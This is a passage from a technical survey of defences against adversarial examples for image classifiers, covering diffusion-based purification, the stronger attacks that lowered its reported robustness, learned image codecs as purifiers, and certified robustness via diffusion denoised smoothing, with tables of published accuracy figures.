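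Mixup inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers tested it by generating several perturbations with weak attacks and averaging them. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack, which reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The same classifier without the defence was 42.5% accurate.

They also broke the detector that Yu, Hu and colleagues proposed as an improvement on feature squeezing. The detector checks that a prediction survives random noise and that the image is not too far from a decision boundary. The attack made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it back towards the original image until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

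By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues defeated them with existing techniques, using simpler and better-chosen loss functions. They caution against reusing their attacks as a standard test, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

### The value of a better image model

Defense-GAN gives the clearest measure of how much a good image model helps. If it had always found the generated image closest to its input, an attacker on MNIST would have needed a perturbation about 46% larger than without the defence. The corresponding increase for MagNet, which uses small autoencoders, was 37%. The figures come from different classifiers and attacks, but they provide no evidence that restricting the classifier to a generator's images makes it much safer. A generator can produce an odd but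 plausible 4 that the classifier labels as a 9, and the search for the closest image does not exclude such images.

A generative model may be more useful for training the classifier than for filtering its inputs. Jalal and colleagues used one to find pairs of similar generated images that the classifier labelled differently, then trained the classifier to treat them alike. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, this raised MNIST accuracy under projected gradient descent at an L2 budget of 1.5 from 91.9%, the best earlier result, to 96.3%. At a budget of 2.5, accuracy was still 95.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method fell from 89.9% to 76.1%. Such a small drop under a much larger budget resembles a warning sign of gradient masking, so a stronger attack might reduce the gain.

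Better image models make it easier to preserve clean accuracy on complex pictures, a difficulty that limited PixelDefend on CIFAR-10. This is one reason researchers who still work on purification have replaced PixelCNNs and GANs with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Others have kept the trained denoiser but add a known amount of random noise first, which lets them prove how large a perturbation the system can withstand.

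## Purification with diffusion models and learned compression

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, which is close to what a purifier has to do, although an attacker's perturbation is not ordinary noise. The first tests made diffusion purifiers look much stronger than they were.

### How a diffusion model works

Training mixes clean images with random noise in known proportions. If x is an image whose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noisy version at time t is

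xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z

where z is standard normal noise, with a separate value for every pixel value. As t goes from 1 to 1,000, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades and the noise takes over. A neural network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise, with the squared error ‖z − ẑ(xₜ, t)‖² as its loss.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards one step at a time:

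xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − ẑ(xₜ, t) · βₜ / √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z′

Here βₜ is the variance of the noise that training adds between times t − 1 and t. Each backward step removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise z′, scaled by σₜ. Because of the fresh noise, two runs from the same starting point produce different images.

### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier built from ready-made diffusion models. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image with the first formula above, up to a chosen time t*, and then runs the backward steps from t* to 0. An unchanged classifier labels the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs adversarial examples for training.

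The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation so that denoising removes both. In the noise schedule given in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, aₜ is 0.897, so the formula multiplies the image by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.321. On the 0–255 scale, a perturbation of 8 at a single pixel shrinks to 7.6, while the noise there has a standard deviation of 41, more than five times as large.

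But the attacker's changes are coordinated. Suppose the attacker has moved all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, some up and some down. Someone who knows the pattern can flip the sign of each value that was moved down, then add up all the noisy values. The attacker's shifts add up to about 23,300, while the noise mostly cancels and typically contributes only 41 × √3,072, or about 2,300, so the pattern as a whole is still about ten times as strong as the noise meant to hide it.

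| Noising steps | Image multiplied by | Attacker's shift of 8 becomes | Noise (standard deviation) | Whole pattern compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 8.0 | 14 | 32 times |
| 100 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 41 | 10 times |
| 300 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 99 | 2.8 times |
| 500 | 0.28 | 2.2 | 122 | 1.0 times |

Hiding the whole adversarial pattern would take about 500 diffusion steps, by which time the picture would have lost most of its contrast. DiffPure uses about 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet, so it depends on the denoiser not reproducing the pattern. There is no particular reason to expect a denoiser to reproduce a pattern that was absent from its training data, but an attacker who knows about the denoiser can look for patterns that it does reproduce.

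Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. The proof doesn't say how close they are at t*. A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean one:

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. Without any noising, γ is 0 and the limit is simply the size of the perturbation. Adding noise only raises the limit, so the theorem captures what noising costs in lost detail and says nothing about its benefit.

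In experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as the number of noising steps, t*, increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, because too little noise left the attack effective and too much could change what the image showed. Nie and colleagues got the best results with between 75 and 150 steps, depending on the attack. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy peaked at about 200 steps.

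### The accuracy first reported

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the corresponding figures were 40.9% and 37.9%.

Adversarially trained networks also have trouble with attacks they weren't trained on. Nie and colleagues tried an attack that warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks classified only 4.8% of the warped images correctly, compared with 55.0% for DiffPure. Purification is attractive because the defender doesn't have to guess which norm the attacker will use.

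An attack that uses no gradients left 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, as expected without gradient masking. Nie and colleagues took this as direct evidence that DiffPure did not rely on masking. But the check shows only that using the gradients worked better than using none, and the gradients could still have been poor.

### Getting a usable gradient

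DiffPure runs a deep network around a hundred times for each image. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run, so its memory use grows with the number of runs. Nie and colleagues kept memory use constant with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation alongside it. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a computer solves the equation. They checked the gradient on a one-dimensional example with a known answer and found that the error shrank as the solver took smaller steps.

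Lee and Kim found that adjoint gradients gave a much weaker attack on DiffPure than gradients from a shortened denoising process. The shortened process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so it fits in memory and they could backpropagate through it directly. They then tested the resulting images on the full DiffPure. Under projected gradient descent with EOT, which averages over random draws, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shortened process.

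The measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With gradients from the shortened process, accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, almost 17 percentage points higher than under plain projected gradient descent with 200 steps and 20 draws per step (4,000 gradients per image). AutoAttack was a poor test of this randomised defence, as it was of the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues studied.

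Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, removed the memory limit without shortening the purification. Their attack runs the whole purification once and stores only the image after each step. It then works backwards through the steps one at a time, recomputing each one, passing the gradient through it and freeing the memory. This used less than a tenth of the memory of the ordinary method, and memory use did not grow with the number of steps.

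Exact gradients can still vanish on the way back through thousands of layers. Kang and colleagues therefore gave the attack something to aim at along the way. The noisy image on the way up, xₜ, should resemble the partly denoised image on the way down, x′ₜ, so the attack tries to drive them apart at many times t as well as to fool the classifier:

maximise over t, on average: w(t) · distance(xₜ, x′ₜ)

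where w(t) sets the weight of each time. Spreading this loss over the whole process worked better than applying it only at the start or the end. Nie and colleagues had tried attacking the diffusion model alone, by maximising the error of its final output, and found this weaker than attacking the whole system. DiffAttack uses both goals.

The table shows DiffPure's accuracy under each evaluation. Kang and colleagues report reductions relative to earlier attacks, including Nie and colleagues', so readers cannot simply subtract those reductions from Lee and Kim's figures.

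| Evaluation | Source of the gradient | Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNet, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Classifier alone | AutoAttack (static) | 89.6% | 67.0% |
| Nie and colleagues | Identity function (BPDA) | BPDA with EOT | 81.4% | – |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.6% | 40.9% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4% | – |
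| Lee and Kim | Shortened denoising | AutoAttack | 63.6% | – |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened denoising | PGD with EOT | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | Full process, one segment at a time | DiffAttack | More than 20 points lower | More than 10 points lower |

A static attack has almost no effect on DiffPure, since the accuracy in the first row is about the same as its clean accuracy. BPDA with the identity function broke PixelDefend, but it is also weak against DiffPure, which regenerates so much of the image that its output is no longer close to its input.

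*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, re-tested DiffPure with full gradients, again using 200 steps and 20 draws. Accuracy was 45.8% with 100 denoising steps. This is very close to Lee and Kim's figure, so their shortcut seems to have weakened the attack very little.

The fall on ImageNet looks small, from 40.9% to 38.7%, but Lee and Kim could run only 20 attack steps there, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10.

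### Steering, repetition and repeated attempts

Weak attacks also hid differences between purifiers. GDMP, a close relative of DiffPure, steers the denoising towards the input image to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with and without steering. Under BPDA, accuracy was about 75% either way. Under projected gradient descent with direct gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without steering and 6.9% with the type of steering that preserved the most structure. This steering raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%. It presumably restores the attacker's changes along with the genuine detail.

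Lee and Kim then designed a stronger purifier. It adds noise to the image and removes it eight times, using more noise in the last two rounds, and combines the predictions from ten runs. Under their attack it kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for the new defence.

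Räber and colleagues attacked a lighter version with nine denoising steps, which let them compute the whole gradient. They started from 64 ImageNet images that this version classified correctly and used a budget of 8, twice Lee and Kim's. Over the second half of a 100-step attack, accuracy averaged 28.1%, or about 20% if we include the images that the purifier gets wrong without any attack. The result doesn't contradict Lee and Kim's 42.2%, because the budget was larger and the defence lighter, but it shows that the purifier has usable gradients.

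In the same test, only 14.1% of the images stayed correctly classified at all 100 steps, half the average accuracy. As with other random defences, the number of attempts matters because an attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two later attacks deal with these issues in other ways. DiffHammer (2024) evaluates several purifications of each image and replaces the plain average of EOT with a loss based on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and optimising with those estimates. DiffBreak (2025) replaces the L∞ budget with a limit on LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between images using a neural network's features.

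### One surrogate for many purifiers

If images made with Lee and Kim's shortcut, against a three-step or five-step denoiser, fool a purifier with a hundred steps, they may also fool quite different purifiers. Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-style photographs. They attacked a ResNet-50 behind a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then passed the images to eight other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. The attack used no gradients or answers from these eight.

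Their attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary projected gradient descent with 40 steps, five random draws per step and a budget of 4. The table shows the percentage of 500 images that each system misclassified. All the attacks except static PGD used the three-step surrogate.

| Purifier under attack | No attack | Static PGD | DiffAttack | DiffHammer | DiffBreak | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
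| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 68.8 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 69.4 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 78.4 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 77.0 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 65.6 | 51.6 | 56.4 | 69.6 |
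| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 91.2 |

The last five rows are diffusion purifiers. DiffBreak's column is only roughly comparable with the others because its attack limits visible difference instead of the L∞ norm.

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4% for PGDTransfer, but this includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier. The average is 79.5% over the eight purifiers and 72.6% over the five diffusion purifiers. Some of these successes are errors that would occur without an attack, as the first column of figures shows, but they are too few to change the overall result.

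This attack seems to have been more effective against DiffPure than Lee and Kim's white-box test. Of the images that DiffPure classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 38% correctly under PGDTransfer, compared with 54% in Lee and Kim's ImageNet test at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but it suggests that 20 attack steps were too few and that DiffPure's 38.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet is an overestimate.

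The attack depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. When Wang and colleagues used a mean filter as the surrogate, their examples succeeded against that filter every time but against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. A weak filter lets through patterns that a stronger one removes. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate at least somewhat like the strongest purifier the defender might use, and public code for diffusion purifiers makes one easy to find. A defender who switched between these purifiers at random, as Meng and Chen suggested for MagNet's autoencoders, would gain little.

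The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the classifier behind the purifier was always the same ResNet-50 and the attacker had all of its parameters. Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier. The results show only that keeping the purifier secret offers little protection once the attacker has the classifier. Without purifiers, PGD examples made for this ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers only 2.8% of the time at the same budget. How well the attack would work against a purifier in front of a private classifier remains open.

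### Codecs that invent detail

An image codec compresses a picture into a file and rebuilds it. JPEG follows fixed rules, but a learned codec is an autoencoder, like MagNet's reformer. It rounds the numbers in its hidden representation before the decoder rebuilds the image from them, and its training also rewards a small file:

L = bits + λ · distortion − β · realism

Distortion is the distance between the rebuilt image and the original. Realism measures how closely rebuilt images in general resemble natural photographs, without comparing each one with its original. The weights λ and β set the balance.

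Minimising distortion conflicts with producing realistic images. If the file has no room for the exact texture of a tree's leaves, a codec that minimises distortion produces a green blur, because a blur is never very different from the original. A codec trained for realism generates leaves that look right but were not in the original. File size is irrelevant for a purifier, since only the rebuilt image matters.

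Räber and colleagues put several codecs in front of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and attacked each combination in up to six ways. Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, so the same network can produce more or less realistic images. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images. The table gives the accuracy of each combination, in per cent, under the most effective attack on it.

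| Codec | Realism | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 70.3 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| ELIC | Low | 60.0 | 16.4 | 5.0 |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| HiFiC | High | 61.5 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| MRIC | Low | 52.8 | 26.7 | 12.2 |
| MRIC | High | 63.1 | 39.0 | 21.1 |
| CRDR | Low | 46.0 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| CRDR | High | 61.7 | 34.5 | 21.2 |

In all three pairs, the realistic version was harder to attack. Räber and colleagues suggest this is because realistic images lack the blur and blocks that confuse classifiers, and because the invented texture covers some of the attacker's pattern.

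The first reason applies without any attack and accounts for part of the gain. Increasing the realism of CRDR raised clean accuracy from 46.0% to 61.7%, so the classifier started with more correct answers. Of the images it classified correctly when clean, 35% remained correctly classified under attack at a budget of 4 with low realism, compared with 56% with high realism. Realism evidently helped beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

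### Were the gradients masked?

White-box tests can be misleading, as they were for the Hyperprior codec. After 400 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 16, the classifier still labelled 77.8% of the codec's output images correctly. Räber and colleagues got almost the same result when they replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers, so the real gradient had been useless to the attack. When they instead used the gradient of a small network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell to 1.0% at a budget of 4.

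With CRDR, by contrast, attacks at a budget of 4 worked better using its own gradients than those of the imitation network or the identity function. At a budget of 16, a long attack brought accuracy close to zero. Räber and colleagues also found that the loss surface around attacked images was about six times as rough with CRDR as with the classifier alone, but no rougher at high realism than at low. They conclude that some gradient masking is present and that realism doesn't add to it.

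Another of their attacks took the gradient from CRDR at a lower realism setting than the defence used. This reduced accuracy at a budget of 8 from 23.9% to 21.2%, so gradients from the defence's own setting were slightly less effective for the attack.

The length of the attack made a larger difference. Most of the results above come from attacks with only ten steps. For CRDR, Räber and colleagues also ran longer ones on 5,000 images:

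| PGD steps | Low realism, budget 4 | High realism, budget 4 | High realism, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

At a budget of 4, accuracy at high realism fell by nearly half when the attack was extended from 10 steps to 400. It remained higher than at low realism, and the figures were levelling off. The effect of realism therefore looks genuine, but 19% is a better estimate of CRDR's robustness than the 34.5% in the earlier table. MRIC's 39.0% has not been tested against the longer attack and would probably fall too.

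A better attack could still lower these figures, as results with repeated compression suggest. Räber and colleagues defended a classifier by compressing each image with JPEG 50 times. At a budget of 8, accuracy was 67.9% when they attacked through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when they attacked through a single round. Attacks on repeated CRDR also worked better when they went through fewer rounds than the defence used, which Räber and colleagues take as a sign of masking that standard attacks don't fully overcome. Nearly all of their attacks used the ordinary classification loss, and they suggest that a loss aimed at the content a codec preserves might do better.

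They left out diffusion-based codecs, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them took too much computation. Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of how these codecs might fare under attack. The diffusion purifiers in their study mostly held up better than JPEG and the simple filters, as expected from the argument about realism, but PGDTransfer still fooled every diffusion purifier on more than half of the images.

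### Comparison with adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared purification with adversarial training on the same types of classifier. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the best adversarially trained network they list in each case.

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 66.0 | 46.8 | 55.8 |
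| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8 | 70.0 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 42.2 |

Adversarial training does clearly better than purification on the two datasets of small images. On ImageNet the methods look about equal, and purification has higher clean accuracy (71% compared with 64%). But the purifiers' ImageNet scores come from the short attack that PGDTransfer seems to have improved on.

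Adversarially trained ImageNet models have also improved greatly since that comparison. In 2025 Räber and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack eleven of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The models had 76% to 81% clean accuracy, and 58% to 71% under attack at a budget of 4. These networks are larger and newer than a ResNet-50, so the gap to CRDR's 19% is not all due to the defence. The attack on the leaderboard models was also shorter than the 400-step test of CRDR.

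Putting a purifier in front of a robust model lowered its accuracy under attack. CRDR did this to all eleven models, by 4 to 6 percentage points at an attack budget of 4. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training were stronger together, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when attacking with better gradients. One CIFAR-10 network classified 69.0% of attacked images correctly by itself, 58.2% after 100 steps of noising and 53.0% after 200. The purifier removes detail that the robust network has learned to rely on and gives little protection in return.

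Purification still has an advantage when retraining is impossible or the kind of attack is unknown. The best evidence that it works against unfamiliar attacks is DiffPure's 55.0% on warped images, but that figure predates Lee and Kim's work, and a better attack might well reduce it.

### What purification costs to run

Nie and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 took 0.06 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor, and 17 seconds with DiffPure in front of it. Lee and Kim's repeated version is slower still. Räber and colleagues measured over an hour for 100 images on a different processor, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR and half a second for the classifier.

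The amount of computation also makes the defence slow to test. Räber and colleagues' attack on the nine-step purifier took two days on two high-end processors to process 64 images. PGDTransfer takes 2.3 minutes per image because it works through three denoising steps instead of the full process. The defender has to purify every image that arrives, while an attacker only has to process the images they want to alter.

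## Denoising with a provable guarantee

The robust accuracies measured for purifiers are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing provides a lower limit by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, whatever network the defender uses. A denoiser makes the method practical for classifiers that were never trained for it.

### Randomised smoothing

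Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of the input x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs f on all of them. It returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + z) = c), where z is the noise

Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this procedure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible without knowing more about f. If f chooses the majority class with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of

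R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R, the certified radius, is about 0.64.

The certified L2 radius of 0.64 is small. If an attacker changes every value of a 224×224 colour photograph by 8 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbation has an L2 size of about 12.2, nineteen times that radius. An L2 change of 0.64 would move each value by only 0.4 if spread evenly over the photograph, but it could be plainly visible if concentrated in a few places. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 or a hundred pixels by 25.

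### Why the guarantee holds against every attacker

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud moves with it but keeps its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose f labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". The attacker does best if the other 10% lies entirely in the direction of the attack. The worst possible classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the near side. The boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, because that is where it cuts off 10% of the cloud. After the attack, the share of the cloud labelled "cat" is

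Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of 0.3 lowers this share from 90% to 75%. At 0.64 the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the share is 50%. At 1.0 it is 24%, and "cat" loses the vote. These shares are lower bounds, and "cat" will usually keep more votes in practice because a real network's boundary is less favourable to the attacker.

The calculation allows for the worst classifier and the worst direction, so the guarantee holds even if a white-box attacker knows every parameter and σ, replaces missing gradients or averages over the noise. Only the noise itself must stay secret, and the defender draws it after the image arrives. An attacker who could predict the noise could search for an image that changes the vote for those particular draws.

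### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class, then another 100,000 to count how often the network predicted that class. From the count they calculated a lower bound on p that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound was ½ or less, the system abstained. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

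The number of votes limits the radius. If "cat" wins 90% of the votes with σ = 0.5, 100 votes certify a radius of about 0.38 and 100,000 certify 0.63. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1, so at this confidence level 10,000 unanimous votes certify at most 3.2σ, and 100,000 certify at most 3.8σ. To certify a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 votes, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure almost all of the picture.

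Labelling an image is much faster than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to label one using 100 copies. However, the system abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, compared with 1% when it used 10,000.

An attacker can also make the system abstain, since the guarantee only rules out a change of label. A perturbation slightly smaller than R may reduce the majority class to just over half the votes, which is too close for the system to determine which class is ahead. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the majority class keeps a clear lead.

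A certificate shows only that the label is the same throughout the region, and that label may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r.

### Putting a denoiser in front

The theorem holds for any classifier, but an ordinary one gets poor certificates because it can't recognise noisy images. Even the lowest noise level in common use, σ = 0.25, is a standard deviation of 64 on the 0–255 scale. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a trained denoiser D in front of it, so each vote is f(D(x + z)).

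The proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as one function, so it needs no further assumptions. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation, which the guided denoiser and APE-GAN failed to remove. If it does this badly, the votes agree less and the radius shrinks or the system abstains, but any certificate the system issues is still valid.

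Salman and colleagues found that minimising pixel error was not the best way to train their denoiser, as Liao and colleagues had found with their guided denoiser. They got larger certified radii by training it so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean one, although the denoised images contained strange artefacts.

On ImageNet, an unchanged ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one. When Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using a different classifier, it was still 31%. Using a different classifier let them defend four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the models. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each image. With σ = 0.25, this limits the certified radius to about 0.37 at the confidence level Cohen and colleagues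 used.

### Diffusion models as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. A diffusion model expects an image that has faded by a factor of √aₜ as well as gained noise, so the defender has to find the time t at which its noise matches σ. With σ measured on the model's own pixel scale, the condition is

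σ² = (1 − aₜ) / aₜ

The defender multiplies the noisy image by √aₜ and gives it to the model. Noise of 0.5 becomes 1.0 when pixel values are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so aₜ must be 0.5. In the noise schedule described for DiffPure, aₜ reaches 0.5 after about 260 of the 1,000 steps. Noise of 0.25 corresponds to about 145 steps, close to the 150 that DiffPure uses on ImageNet.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per copy, taking its immediate estimate of the clean image. This is faster than removing the noise in many small steps, and the classifier recognised the results better. The one-step images were blurry but mostly faithful, while the step-by-step process added sharp details that sometimes belonged to another class. The fresh noise added at each step may cause these errors. A step-by-step version without this noise needed 35 runs of the model per copy but gave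 better accuracy than a single step.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. A dash means that no figure was reported.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 44–67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 38–60 | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
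| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds what 10,000 votes can certify. Papers usually report the best σ for each radius, which makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because a real system's noise level has to be set before the size of the attack is known.

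Carlini and colleagues say that their method beats every earlier defence on ImageNet up to a radius of 2, but their own comparison includes slightly better earlier results at 1.5 (39.8%) and 2.0 (30.4%), from networks trained for smoothing. The improvement is large at 0.5, where the best earlier figure was 57%.

Much of the improvement came from a better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a network that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, repeated the method with a smaller network that labels 81.35% correctly, certified accuracy fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.0, still well above the results with Salman and colleagues' denoisers. An advantage of keeping the denoiser and classifier separate is that a defender can improve the defence just by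 installing a better classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the results in per cent were as follows, again with the best σ for each radius:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 65–75 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues | 44–72 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier unchanged | 77–88 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
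| Carlini and colleagues, classifier fine-tuned | 82–91 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

### The difference from an ordinary purifier

Diffusion denoised smoothing and DiffPure can use the same diffusion model, the same classifier and similar amounts of noise, but the defender uses them differently in each method.

| | DiffPure | Diffusion denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies per image | One | 10,000 (ImageNet) or 100,000 (CIFAR-10) for a certificate |
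| Denoising | Many steps | One step |
| Output | The label of the purified image | The majority label with a radius, or an abstention |
| Evidence of robustness | The best attack tried so far | A statistical bound on the majority's share of the votes |

DiffPure also adds random Gaussian noise, so the theorem would apply if someone ran DiffPure thousands of times per image and counted the votes. A single run gives only one vote, which isn't enough to tell a 51% majority from a 99.9% one. The theorem would also apply to a median filter or an autoencoder, though a filter that can't remove heavy Gaussian noise would rarely produce a useful radius.

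Smoothing's guaranteed accuracy is lower than DiffPure's measured accuracy. DiffPure's figures are for L∞ budgets of 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 7.3% for Carlini and colleagues' method at a radius of 1.75, whereas DiffPure kept 46.8% under Lee and Kim's attack. The smoothed classifier might do far better than 7.3% against real attacks, but nobody can prove that from the votes.

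On ImageNet, even changing every value by the smallest step an 8-bit file can record gives an L2 distance of 1.52. The certified radii look more useful against attacks that minimise L2 distance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed ImageNet photographs by 0.7 to 1.0 on average, and a system with σ = 0.5 can certify radii of that size.

The guarantee is in the L2 norm because the noise is Gaussian. Cohen and colleagues prove that the region a defender can certify from the vote shares alone is exactly an L2 ball. Other kinds of noise suit other norms, such as uniform noise for L1, and Salman and colleagues point out that the denoiser would then have to be trained on that noise.

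### How far the results have moved

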